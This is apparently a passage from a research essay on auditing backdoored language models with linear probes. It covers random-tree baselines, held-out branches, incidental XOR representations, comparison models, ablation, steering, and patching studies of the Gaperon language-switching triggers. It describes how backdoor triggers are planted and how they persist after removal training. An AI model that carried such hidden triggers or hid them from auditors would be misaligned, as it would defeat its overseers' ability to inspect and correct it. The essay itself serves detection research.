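Comparing probes is simpler if the conditions are independent and each holds half the time. Swapping or negating them then leaves the distribution of users unchanged, so all 80,640 trees have the same majority and additive baselines. With Järviniemi's uneven frequencies, some trees are easier than others, so the tester has to compare each probe's score with its own tree's baselines. Even with equal frequencies, the model may represent gender more clearly than an age of 45. Using made-up attributes, as Järviniemi suggests, would reduce that difference.

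If $k$ of $m$ random trees score at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + m}$$

estimates how often a tree with no special status would do so well. With 999 random trees, the smallest possible value is 0.001. The spread of scores is just as informative, as these invented results show:

| Real tree | Most random trees | Likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100% | 98–100% | The activations keep the kinds of user apart, and the probe can learn any tree |
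| 100% | 75–85% | The activations favour the real tree |
| 85% | 82–88% | The model mixes biographical details in a general way |
| 85% | 70–76% | A weakened signal for the real tree, or parts of it, remains |

Either of the last two rows could describe the 85% that Järviniemi measured after removing the behaviour, since he didn't test any other trees.

Some random trees resemble the real one. If a random tree differs from the real one only in having one bottom condition reversed, and the conditions are evenly balanced, the two trees still agree on three-quarters of users. A probe for such a tree can score well by using the signal for the real trigger. The tester can leave these trees out, or plot each tree's score against its agreement with the real one. If the backdoor training favoured the real tree, scores should tend to rise with agreement.

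In the first row, the probes have reached maximum accuracy, as Shalev Merin's did on pairs of digits, so the comparison is useless. If one tree is easier to learn than the rest, training the probes on fewer prompts would separate their scores, and measuring description length would also show the difference. The other remedy is to change the split so that memorising no longer works.

### Holding out whole combinations

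A probe could succeed by memorizing the label for each kind of user. The tester can prevent this by splitting the data by kind of user rather than by individual prompt, for example by training the probe on 96 of the 128 kinds and testing it only on the other 32.

For the decision tree, this check is still too lenient. A held-out employed man with a doctorate will usually have counterparts in the training set who differ only in irrelevant details such as account or age. A probe that has learned "employed man with a doctorate" as a separate signal will recognise him.

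A stricter split leaves an entire branch out of training. Suppose the probe is trained on employed men and everyone who isn't male, then tested on unemployed men, half of them married. A lookup table would have no entry for these men. Marriage doesn't affect the label anywhere in the training set, so nothing would lead a weighted sum of the separate conditions to give it any weight. If the model represents each branch separately, the signal for married unemployed men is absent from the training data, and the probe can't learn to add it. In all three cases, test accuracy should be near chance.

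A probe can do well on this test if the model has one signal for the whole trigger, because training on the other branches is enough to find that signal. Success would be much stronger evidence that the model *computes* the trigger than a high score on a random split would be. The tester should use the AUROC within the held-out branch, since the probe's threshold may be wrong for a group missing from its training data.

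Failure on held-out inputs is harder to interpret. If the trigger is exclusive-or and the tester holds out the inputs that meet both conditions, a probe that reads only the separate conditions will learn "at least one" from the rest and get every held-out input wrong. A probe may make the same error even if the model represents exclusive-or. In a simple case with no noise and perpendicular signals, the probe whose boundary stays as far as possible from the training examples will classify the held-out inputs correctly only if the exclusive-or signal is more than about 1.2 times as strong as the signal for each condition.

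### When the split itself pushes accuracy below chance

Below-chance accuracy can also come from an ordinary random split, as an online discussion of exclusive-or probes showed. A researcher had trained probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, and some of the probes scored below 50%. A commenter asked how this was possible, since a probe that learns nothing should at worst guess the more common label.

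The data consisted of 1,500 true or false statements about where cities are and 1,500 negated versions. The researcher trained the probe on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the 2,400 training statements were few enough for a probe to fit almost any labels by picking up accidental patterns.

The split caused a problem because chance correlations in the training set were reversed in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If eight go into the training set and five of those are true, the two left for testing must both be false. A probe that has learned to associate India with true statements will get both wrong. The researcher and the commenter agreed that the two sets came from the same distribution but were not independent.

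The negated statements probably made this worse. "Chicago is in Madagascar" is false and "Chicago is not in Madagascar" is true, so a probe that memorised the first statement's label from its place names would mislabel the second. With this split, about 80% of the test statements had their opposite in the training set.

The commenter suggested drawing both sets from the full data with replacement, which removes the dependence but lets some statements appear in both sets. The researcher also reran the probes on 10,000 generated inputs as a check. Another solution for paired statements is to keep each pair on the same side of the split.

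Testing a complex trigger with near misses carries the same risk. Two biographies of a single man with a doctorate can differ by one word, "unemployed" or "employed", and have opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that memorises the rest of the biography will get the test example wrong. Such errors make a weak probe look even weaker, but they can also make a good result look better than it is. If the split lowers accuracy on the control task to 40% when chance is 50%, the probe's selectivity rises by ten points even though it has learned nothing more about the trigger.

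## Comparing with models that were not trained on the trigger

The most serious problem for the argument from a complicated trigger is incidental representation, where a combination can be decoded from an ordinary model that has no evident use for it. The more often this happens in ordinary models, the weaker the argument is.

### Exclusive-or in an ordinary model

The main evidence comes from experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024). Rohin Shah had suggested in an online comment thread that when a language model linearly represents two features, it often linearly represents their exclusive-or (XOR) too, even if it has no obvious need for it. Marks found this so implausible that he ran the experiments to refute it, but the results supported it.

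Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and short statements about where cities are, along with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of these sentences and "Bob:" in front of the rest, as in "Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico." Each sentence has three yes-or-no properties: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. He trained linear probes on the residual stream at layer 14, at the full stop ending each sentence.

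The exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" holds for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. A model has no obvious reason to track that category, yet the probe for it had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, far above the 75% that a weighted sum of the two conditions can reach. Marks found the same for the other pairs of properties, when he moved the names to the end, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

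In a further test, he centred the data by subtracting the plain statements' average activation from each plain statement's activation, and did the same for the negated statements. This prevents a linear probe from detecting "not", but probes could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" with "Alice" and with truth.

Some algebra shows what this test adds. Let $x_1$ be 1 for "Alice" and $x_2$ be 1 for "not", and allow for an interaction between them:

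$$h = c + x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_1 x_2\, u$$

If each name occurs half the time, centring turns this into

$$h' = \begin{cases} (x_1 - \tfrac12)\, v_1 & \text{if } x_2 = 0 \\ (x_1 - \tfrac12)\,(v_1 + u) & \text{if } x_2 = 1 \end{cases}$$

Without an interaction ($u = 0$), the centred activations don't depend on "not", and the best possible accuracy on the exclusive-or drops from 75% to 50%. With an interaction that points in a different direction from $v_1$, the probe can choose weights for which "Alice" raises the score in plain statements and lowers it in negated ones. So the result shows that the name changes the activations somewhat differently depending on whether the sentence contains "not". This can happen without a dedicated signal for the exclusive-or, so the result is weaker than it first sounds.

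The difference can also be small. In an invented example, each condition shifts the activations by one unit and the interaction shifts them by a tenth of a unit, all in perpendicular directions. A probe can read the exclusive-or with 99% accuracy if the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of at most about 0.01. It can read one condition equally well with a standard deviation of up to about 0.2, twenty times as large.

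Marks's plots are consistent with the signal being faint. Sentences differed along the first principal component by whether they contained "not" and along the third by the name, but the exclusive-or of the two only started to show from about the sixth component onwards.

How well probes transfer to new data is further evidence that the exclusive-or signal is faint. In a training set of Alice's statements only, "true" and "true exclusive-or Alice" carry the same information, so a truth probe will use both. On Bob's statements the second signal flips. If it is $r$ times as strong as the first, and the probe weights each signal by its strength, the gap between the scores of true and false statements shrinks from $1 + r^2$ to $1 - r^2$. If the signals were equally strong, there would be no gap and the probe would be 50% accurate. In Marks's experiment a truth probe trained on Alice's statements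 worked fine on Bob's. Transfer from plain to negated statements was worse.

### Why a useless combination becomes readable

The simplest explanation is that a network applies so many nonlinear steps to its inputs that one of the resulting directions might match the exclusive-or by chance. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which erases what the model learned in training but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not", since each token kept a consistent embedding, but the probe for their exclusive-or did not exceed 75% accuracy. (Probes on this network sometimes scored below 50% because of the train-test split.) Marks concluded that chance mixing was not the explanation.

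That conclusion may be too strong. One commenter passed random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten untrained layers, and found that a probe could read the exclusive-or of two entries only if the input repeated every entry many times. Repetition presumably helps because the probe can average many noisy copies of the same faint interaction. Trained transformers often carry a feature redundantly too, though the commenter wasn't sure they do so enough to have the same effect. Shuffling could therefore have removed the exclusive-or by removing the redundancy.

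Another commenter blamed interference. An attention head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so a head that helps carry both the name and the "not" to the full stop will carry less of the name when "not" is present. Neurons that respond to both conditions would have a similar effect. This would produce the interaction $u$ in the algebra above without any pressure to represent the exclusive-or. The commenter expected some sign of it even in small models. When others looked at Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at training step 16,000.

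Marks leaned towards a different account. Some combinations are useful for a model to represent, such as the first name "Michael" with the last name "Jordan". Many features of this kind could each correlate slightly with an arbitrary combination, and a probe could add them up. He admitted that near-perfect accuracy would require either very many such features or a few very clean ones, and that either would surprise him.

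The combination may also be useful. Shah pointed out that if a model has signals for two conditions and their exclusive-or, later layers can read *any* rule about the two conditions linearly. An exclusive-or with "not" might be particularly useful, since negation reverses a statement's truth. A third commenter added that early layers have little information about what later layers will need, so it may help to compute many combinations in advance and discard most of them. If so, the useless combinations should fade in models that developers have pruned or distilled, but nobody in the thread tested this.

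Training produces features that don't help at the position where a probe finds them. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace these features to two sources. The model may compute a feature at one token because later tokens will use it through attention, or because the same weights serve every position and the feature is useful at another one. They trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and measured how much each part of the training signal contributed to its representation of each square. For squares that had no bearing on the next move, the direct contribution of next-move prediction was indistinguishable from zero. The other two sources still pushed the model towards representing these squares, though the total push was weaker than for relevant squares. A feature's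 lack of evident use at the final token of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has no use anywhere.

Interference and usefulness may be hard to separate, because the machinery for one combination also produces others. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute "A and B" for every pair of many inputs, few of which are on at a time, with too few neurons to give each pair its own. A post on the same toy model, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, explains the solution it learned. For any given pair of inputs the neurons fall into four groups. With the other inputs off, they respond like this:

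| Inputs that are on | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same neurons give "and" with weights (4, −4, −4, 4) on the four groups, and exclusive-or with weights (0, 6.7, 6.7, −13.3). No column is a combination of the others, so every rule about the two inputs has a set of weights that produces it. The exclusive-or becomes readable as soon as training requires any logic involving the pair, and perhaps even for unrelated pairs that share the neurons. According to the post, probes generalise anyway because the exclusive-or takes larger weights than a single input does, and the usual penalty on large weights steers a probe away from it.

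When the network's weights were random and only the readout was trainable, it did worse by a constant factor but otherwise behaved similarly. This seems to conflict with Marks's result with shuffled LLaMA. However, the toy network receives its inputs cleanly and in one step, whereas in LLaMA information about the name has to pass through many shuffled layers to reach the full stop.

The same trick works at scale in theory. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a single layer can make the "and" of every pair of inputs linearly readable, provided few inputs are on at once. Given the "and" and the two conditions, a probe can read every exclusive-or as well. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) restates the result, for $d$ inputs and an error of at most $\varepsilon$ the layer needs a width of

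$$m = O(\varepsilon^{-2} \log^8 d)$$

The quantity $\log^8 d$ grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, which answers the objection that a model could never handle so many combinations. But the result is about very large $d$. For 1,000 inputs, $\log^8 d$ is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs.

None of these explanations has decisive evidence behind it. I find interference and the closely related toy model most plausible, because they need the fewest assumptions and predict the faint signal that Marks saw.

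### How far the result extends

The one attempt at replication in the thread failed. A researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews and probed a company-internal model for the exclusive-or of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment individually scored over 90%, but probes for the exclusive-or scored at most 75% at any layer, no better than a weighted sum of the two properties would. The researcher called the result low-confidence. Reviews are longer and more varied than Marks's city statements, and sentiment isn't tied to a single token as "not" is, so incidental combinations may be common only among simple properties in uniform prompts. But typical backdoor tests fit that description well, including the biographies in Järviniemi's experiment.

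Triggers with more conditions raise the question of whether incidental combinations become rarer as they include more conditions. Shah expected them to, whether they arise by accident or because they are useful. Each additional condition would make an accident less likely, and combinations of many conditions would be useful less often. Seven conditions can form 120 exclusive-ors of two or more conditions, of which 21 are pairs.

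Another commenter used a theorem of Forster's to show that linear probes can perfectly read the exclusive-or of every subset of $n$ conditions only if the activations have at least about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so probes can't read them all when there are 25 or more conditions. Seven conditions require only about 11 dimensions, so this limit doesn't rule out a probe reading the decision tree from a model that was not trained on it.

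*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tests whether a combination of three conditions can be predicted from a separate probe score for each. It gave two small Pythia models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained a perfect probe for each of the three conditions. It then used the probe scores to predict whether an odd number of the conditions were true. Linear combinations of the scores did no better than chance, formulas with products of two scores reached an AUROC of at most 0.68, and formulas with products of three were almost perfect. The classifiers received only the three scores, not the activations, so the test can't show whether the activations already contained a signal for the combination.

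The decision tree provides some indirect evidence. Suppose the original Llama had made the product of every *pair* of conditions readable. Keep $m$ as 1 for men and 0 for everyone else, but code the other conditions as +1 if true and −1 if false. A linear probe could then use the score

$$3m(d + r) + 2e(d - r) + 3(1-m)(s + a) + p(s - a)$$

and predict the trigger whenever it is positive. This is right about every man and about 90% of other users, or about 95% on the balanced data. Järviniemi's probe scored 74% on the original model. So either the pairwise products weren't readable at the token he used, or they were too faint for a probe with 1,000 training examples to pick up. I find this mildly reassuring about the tree, but it is a result for one model and one format.

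### What each comparison model excludes

A tester can't predict which combinations a model will represent incidentally, so they have to measure this on a comparison model. There are four main candidates for the comparison model.

Probing a model with random or shuffled weights shows how much a probe can extract from the tokens and the architecture alone. This can reveal that a probe isn't detecting anything the model learned. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tests probes that read chemical properties from a trained molecule-building network and from an untrained copy. The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. On drug-likeness, the main property, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The paper concludes that these probes are not evidence that the network learned chemistry.

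Passing this test means much less than failing it, because random language models represent so little that almost any label that depends on meaning will look impressive by comparison. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in untrained copies of three language models. Of 175 features, none met the paper's threshold in two of the models, and 11 met it in the third.

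Training the random model's token embeddings while leaving its layers random makes it a more demanding baseline. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) shows that training the embeddings is enough for the model to perform many tasks. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses such a baseline and counts information as emerging from pre-training only if the pre-trained model beats it.

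But even this version can't show whether backdoor training taught the model the trigger, because random weights remove everything that pre-training produced, including the incidental combinations the tester most needs to rule out. Suppose someone gives LLaMA-2-13B a backdoor whose trigger is the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", and reports that a probe scores 99% on it and no more than 75% on a copy with shuffled weights. Marks's results show that this gap existed before the backdoor training began, so it isn't evidence that the training taught the model the trigger.

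The original model, before any backdoor training, keeps those combinations and needs no further training. Järviniemi used it, and so did Anthropic's researchers with Claude 2. But a gap in probe accuracy between it and the backdoored model could still come from anything that fine-tuning changed, such as the model's familiarity with the format, its tendency to write "surprise", or how thoroughly it processes the biographies.

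Fine-tuning a comparison model on the same texts with shuffled labels controls for the effects of format and vocabulary. The tester shuffles which biographies go with the "surprise" explanations, so the model sees the same prompts and produces the same words equally often, but nothing in the biography predicts the behaviour. Because this training doesn't reward the model for using the biography, the comparison can't show whether backdoor training merely made the model process biographies more thoroughly. The tester could instead make "surprise" depend on a count, such as whether at least four of the seven conditions hold. The model would then have to use all seven conditions, but would not need to learn branches.

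The best comparison is still a model trained on a different tree, ideally one of the same shape over the same conditions, so that the only difference is that its training gave it no reason to represent this particular tree. This requires a second full training run, and the model must be able to learn the second tree.

| Comparison model | What a gap in accuracy excludes | What could still explain the gap |
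|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled weights | Reading the label from tokens and architecture | Anything learned in pre-training |
| Original model | Combinations that pre-training produced | Any effect of fine-tuning |
| Same texts, unrelated labels | Effects of format and vocabulary | Closer reading of the biographies |
| Different tree, same shape | General reading and mixing of the conditions | Effects specific to this tree, including on its separate conditions |

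The tester should fit a new probe on each model, using the same prompts, data split and choice of layers. Reusing the backdoored model's probe would be unfair, because fine-tuning can move a signal to a different direction without weakening it. The two backdoors should also work about equally well.

### Two models and two trees

With a model for each of two trees, the tester can probe both models for both trees. Relabelling the prompts costs almost nothing, and it gives four accuracies to compare instead of two. Write $\text{acc}_{ij}$ for the accuracy of a probe for tree $j$ on the model trained on tree $i$. The quantity of interest is the difference of differences:

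$$D = (\text{acc}_{11} - \text{acc}_{12}) - (\text{acc}_{21} - \text{acc}_{22})$$

If one tree is easier for probes on any model, that advantage appears in both brackets and cancels. If one model makes everything about the biographies easier to read, the advantage cancels within its own bracket. What remains is the extent to which each model favours the tree it was trained on. Here is an example with invented numbers, which includes the original model for reference:

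| Model | Probe for tree 1 | Probe for tree 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 73% | 71% |
| Trained on tree 1 | 98% | 83% |
| Trained on tree 2 | 81% | 94% |

$$D = (98 - 83) - (81 - 94) = 15 + 13 = 28$$

Half of this, 14 points, is the average advantage a fine-tuned model has on its own tree. The original model averages 72%, and the fine-tuned models average 82% on each other's trees and 96% on their own. Fine-tuning therefore adds 24 points, of which ten come with training on any such tree and 14 come only with training on the tree being tested.

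Suppose that the model trained on tree 1 scores 88% and 87%, and the model trained on tree 2 scores 86% and 85%. Then $D = (88 - 87) - (86 - 85) = 0$. A tester who had only the first model and the original would have seen the score for tree 1 rise from 73% to 88% and might have reported that the model had learned the trigger. The second model's scores show that the rise did not depend on which tree the model was trained on.

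If each of the four accuracies in the first example comes from its own 500 test prompts, sampling error gives $D$ a standard error of about 2.7 points. That ignores differences between training runs, which could easily be larger. Two models trained on the same tree with different random seeds may differ in how accurately a probe can read the tree. More test prompts would reduce only the sampling error, so it is better to train several pairs of models, calculate $D$ for each pair, and look at the spread.

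If all four accuracies are close to 100%, $D$ will be near zero whatever the models represent. The remedies for random trees on a single model, such as fitting the probes on fewer examples, also apply here.

The two trees should agree on about half of all users, which a computer can check for each candidate pair. If the second tree is the first with its answers reversed, changing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other, so $D$ is zero by construction. Balancing the conditions also helps, as it does with random trees.

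Two conditions are too few, because one combined signal already makes every rule about them readable. Three conditions can fail in a less obvious way. It might seem ideal to compare "if A then B, else C" with "if A then C, else B", because the two triggers use each condition in nearly the same role. But if $z$ is the first trigger, the second is exactly

$$B + C - z$$

A probe that can read B, C and the first trigger can therefore calculate the second, so a model that had learned only the first would appear to represent both. With seven conditions, one additional signal lets a probe read far fewer of the other trees.

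For a backdoor that still works, $D$ is almost certain to be positive, because a model that reliably follows tree 1 must compute that tree's value somewhere. The design is more useful after the tester has trained the behaviour away. Järviniemi's data can't show how much of what survived his removal training was specific to his tree. To find out, a tester would train one model on each of two trees, continue training both on normal explanations only, and then calculate $D$. If $D$ stayed well above zero, something specific to each tree would have survived. If it fell to zero while all four accuracies stayed above the original model's, the surviving effect would be a general change in how the models read biographies.

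### What a positive difference leaves open

Even a clearly positive $D$ doesn't prove that the model combines the conditions. The trees use the same conditions but give them different roles. Gender is at the top of Järviniemi's tree and matters for every user, whereas having a doctorate matters only for employed men. Training may make the conditions near the top of a tree, or those that correlate most with the label, easier to read, and these conditions differ between the trees. A weighted sum of the separate conditions would then do better on the tree the model was trained on than on the other.

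The additive baseline limits how much differences in the readability of individual conditions can explain. With evenly balanced conditions, each half of such a tree is an "if-then-else" rule, so no weighted sum can exceed 87.5% on the whole tree. The invented accuracies of 98% and 94% are well above that. If the models had instead scored 86% and 85% on their own trees and 78% and 77% on each other's, $D$ would still be a sizable 16 points, but separate conditions might account for all of it. The tester can check by probing both models for each condition individually. If the seven scores are about the same on the two models, this explanation becomes unlikely.

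A positive $D$ also doesn't show whether the model has a single value for the whole trigger or separate signals for its branches, because both would be equally specific to the tree. Holding out a whole branch is still the better test of which one it has, and the tester can run it on every model in the crossed design.

Finally, while the backdoor still works, the probe may be detecting the model's preparation to write "surprise" rather than a classification of the user. This preparation matches the tree's label only in the model trained on that tree, so it alone would make $D$ positive. A positive $D$ would still mean that the model had computed the trigger, but not necessarily at the point where the probe reads it.

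## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Comparison models can show that training on a trigger left a specific signal in the activations, but not whether the model uses that signal. To find out, the tester has to change the activations while the model runs, usually by removing the probe's direction, adding more of it, or copying in activations from another prompt.

### Removing the probe's direction

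Let $u = w/\lVert w \rVert$ be the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The tester replaces the activations $h$ at the probe's layer and position with

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

and lets the remaining layers run as normal. If triggered prompts stop producing the behaviour, it is tempting to conclude that the model needed the signal, and if they still produce it, that the model didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there.

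Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, deleted the probe's direction, and fitted a new probe to the altered activations. The new probe was about as accurate as the original in every case checked, but the deletion made the model lose close to a third of its accuracy on the bracket task.

Jiang explains this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose the model stores the trigger's value $z$ twice, so that $h = (z, z)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, z)$. If later layers read the first copy, the behaviour disappears even though $z$ is still stored in the second. The behaviour survives if they read the second copy instead, even though it depends on $z$.

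A more thorough method is to fit a probe, delete its direction, fit another, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined this kind of erasure with a measurement of behaviour and called it amnesic probing. Jiang found that the erasure removed 71% and 89% of the task accuracy in two pretrained models, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3%. The random control matters because deleting enough directions will damage any model.

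Even thorough erasure is hard to interpret for a complex trigger. With a balanced exclusive-or, a refitted probe can be at chance while both conditions are still in the activations, so later layers can compute the trigger again. In the decision tree, the separate conditions help predict the label, so erasing everything a linear probe can use also removes some of the information about conditions such as doctorates and marriages. If the model then stops writing "surprise", the erasure may have removed the inputs to the rule rather than its result. Probing for all seven conditions before and after the erasure would show whether those inputs were lost.

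A probe can also depend on features that the model hardly uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe for whether Gemma-2-9B would answer "True" or "False" to factual statements when told to deceive. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked these once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing the shared features changed the answer to 13–27% of the statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, although these features had a large effect on the probe's score. Removing random features changed about 1%.

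Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after every removal, which rules out the most obvious kind of damage. But in one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". They treat this consistency as a sign of causal control, but a model that had become more likely to answer "False" in general would produce the same pattern. For a backdoor, the tester should therefore also check untriggered prompts and unrelated tasks. It also helps to score the behaviour broadly, because a model that replaces "surprising" with "astonishing" may still be responding to the trigger.

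### Adding the direction

Steering does the reverse. The tester adds the direction to an untriggered prompt's activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model now behaves as if the prompt were triggered, the direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour. A sensible strength is the average difference between triggered and untriggered prompts along $u$. Much larger values give the later layers activations they never normally receive, so the outcome says little about how the model works on real prompts.

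The main risk is that the direction causes the behaviour but is unrelated to the trigger. In the "surprise" experiment, a direction that makes the model more likely to write "surprise" would pass the test for every user. Steering the original Llama along the same direction would help detect this. If the original model also starts to write "surprise", the direction probably represents the word.

### Patching activations from another prompt

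*PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The tester runs the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs the second normally. The tester then runs the second prompt again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the first prompt. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replacement activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

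To test a backdoor, the tester copies activations from a triggered prompt into an untriggered one. The effect is usually expressed as the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{untriggered}}}{M_{\text{triggered}} - M_{\text{untriggered}}}$$

Here $M$ measures the behaviour, for example how much more likely the next word is to be French than English. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had the full effect of the trigger.

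Patching can only test what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of untriggered prompt matters a lot. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, therefore changes either the correct option's symbol or its content. For a compound trigger, the natural choice is a prompt that meets all but one of the trigger's conditions.

Patching also has the advantage of using activations the model actually produces. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that replacing activations with zeros or noise can take the model outside its normal range and undermine the analysis.

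How much to copy depends on the question. The final token's whole activation vector late in the network largely determines the next word, so copying it will transfer almost any immediate behaviour. To test the probe, the tester copies only the part along its direction:

$$h' = h_{\text{untriggered}} + u\,u^\top\big(h_{\text{triggered}} - h_{\text{untriggered}}\big)$$

Both positive and negative results can mislead. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which patching a subspace changed the output as if a feature had changed, but through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. *PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the model may have the information in both places and use the other copy.

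### Backdoors that switch the language

Researchers at the French institute Inria have applied these methods to backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

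In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for where the models recognise the trigger phrase. They compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens per word, and copied activations from prompts with the real phrase into prompts with a fake one. At all three model sizes, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

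They also patched individual attention heads, the units within a layer that copy information between positions. Three to six of the ten heads that mattered most for a trigger were also among the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was naturally in the target language. Chance would give almost no overlap. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse some of the heads the model normally uses to choose a language, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that simply removing those heads could degrade the model's general abilities.

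*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the phrase's nine tokens into its last position, and no head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. The last layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

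The researchers tested whether the last position was necessary by replacing its activations with those from prompts where common English words stood in for the trigger. This removed around 95% of the preference for French at each of the three layers they tried. But that position also carries everything else the model needs to predict its next word, so the method does not isolate the backdoor, and it sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

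The choice of replacement affected the results. When the researchers used random noise as the replacement instead of English words, six of ten sample outputs degenerated into text such as repeated characters and code fragments. Restoring the last position's activations at layer 3 recovered 47% of the trigger's effect with English words. It recovered only 1% with noise, because the noise had disrupted the attention heads that were still gathering the phrase.

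Probes for language missed this signal in layers 17 to 26. The paper suggests that the signal is orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. Its own check weakens this explanation, since that direction was poorly defined in those layers. Results from Antoun and colleagues on the same model suggest that the probes simply had the wrong label. At layer 26, they found a single feature that detected the trigger with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

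A good detector may still have little effect on the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They looked for features that fired at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then added individual features to clean prompts, and removed the best detectors from triggered ones. These are the best results at layer 15:

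| Target language | Features from | F1 | Switches when added | Fall in switching when removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

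The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders, but one autoencoder for the residual stream did well on all three measures for French. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999. Adding a feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing the selected features cut French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

The failures at layer 15 are less surprising given that the signal enters the last position in layers 3 to 7. The attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 are only what that layer adds to the residual stream, so removing their features leaves the earlier signal in place. The model may still depend on the information those features represent, even though it can do without the features themselves.

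Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, so inserting one can itself stop the backdoor, as happened in several runs. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a removal only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the autoencoder inserted and all its features intact. Without this rule, they could have mistaken damage from the autoencoder for the effect of removing a feature.

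The German results show that a signal can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient. The researchers attribute the failure to induce German to its small share of the training data, less than 1%. That can't be the whole explanation, because they found a feature that produced German on 93% of clean prompts in an autoencoder trained on text without the triggers. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, but the trigger's features don't provide it. A feature that induces German this reliably may simply represent German, so inducing the behaviour doesn't show that a feature represents the trigger.

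In the final layer, the best French detector fired on 95% of triggered prompts but also on many others, with a precision of only 19%. A method that estimates importance from gradients ranked it and two similar features highly. Yet removing all three left French output at 77%, compared with 71% before. The features probably reflected a choice of language the model had already made.

Someone auditing this model could therefore find a near-perfect detector in the attention output and edit it with no effect, or use language probes and miss a signal that controls the language.

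All of this evidence concerns fixed sequences of tokens, with the partial exception of the French trigger. Five of the six possible orders of its three words work at least 96% of the time, but the model still has to detect at most a combination of three words. A biography requires the model to interpret several lines and combine them using a branching rule, which may happen later in the network. Järviniemi's probe first reached 100% accuracy at layer 13 of 32, about 40% of the way through, but probe accuracy is a different measure from patching.

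### Patching one condition at a time

The decision tree predicts which users each condition should affect, and patching can test these predictions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the general theory. The tester describes the computation at a high level, in this case with the decision tree, then swaps part of the model's activations for those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts.

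Changing a single condition for each of the 128 kinds of user gives 448 distinct pairs. The trigger's value should change in 128 of them and stay the same in the other 320. The table shows what should happen when a condition goes from false to true.

| Condition | Switches the trigger on for | Switches it off for |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Employed men | Nobody |
| Married | Men who are not employed | Nobody |
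| Secure connection | Non-male users with a premium account | Nobody |
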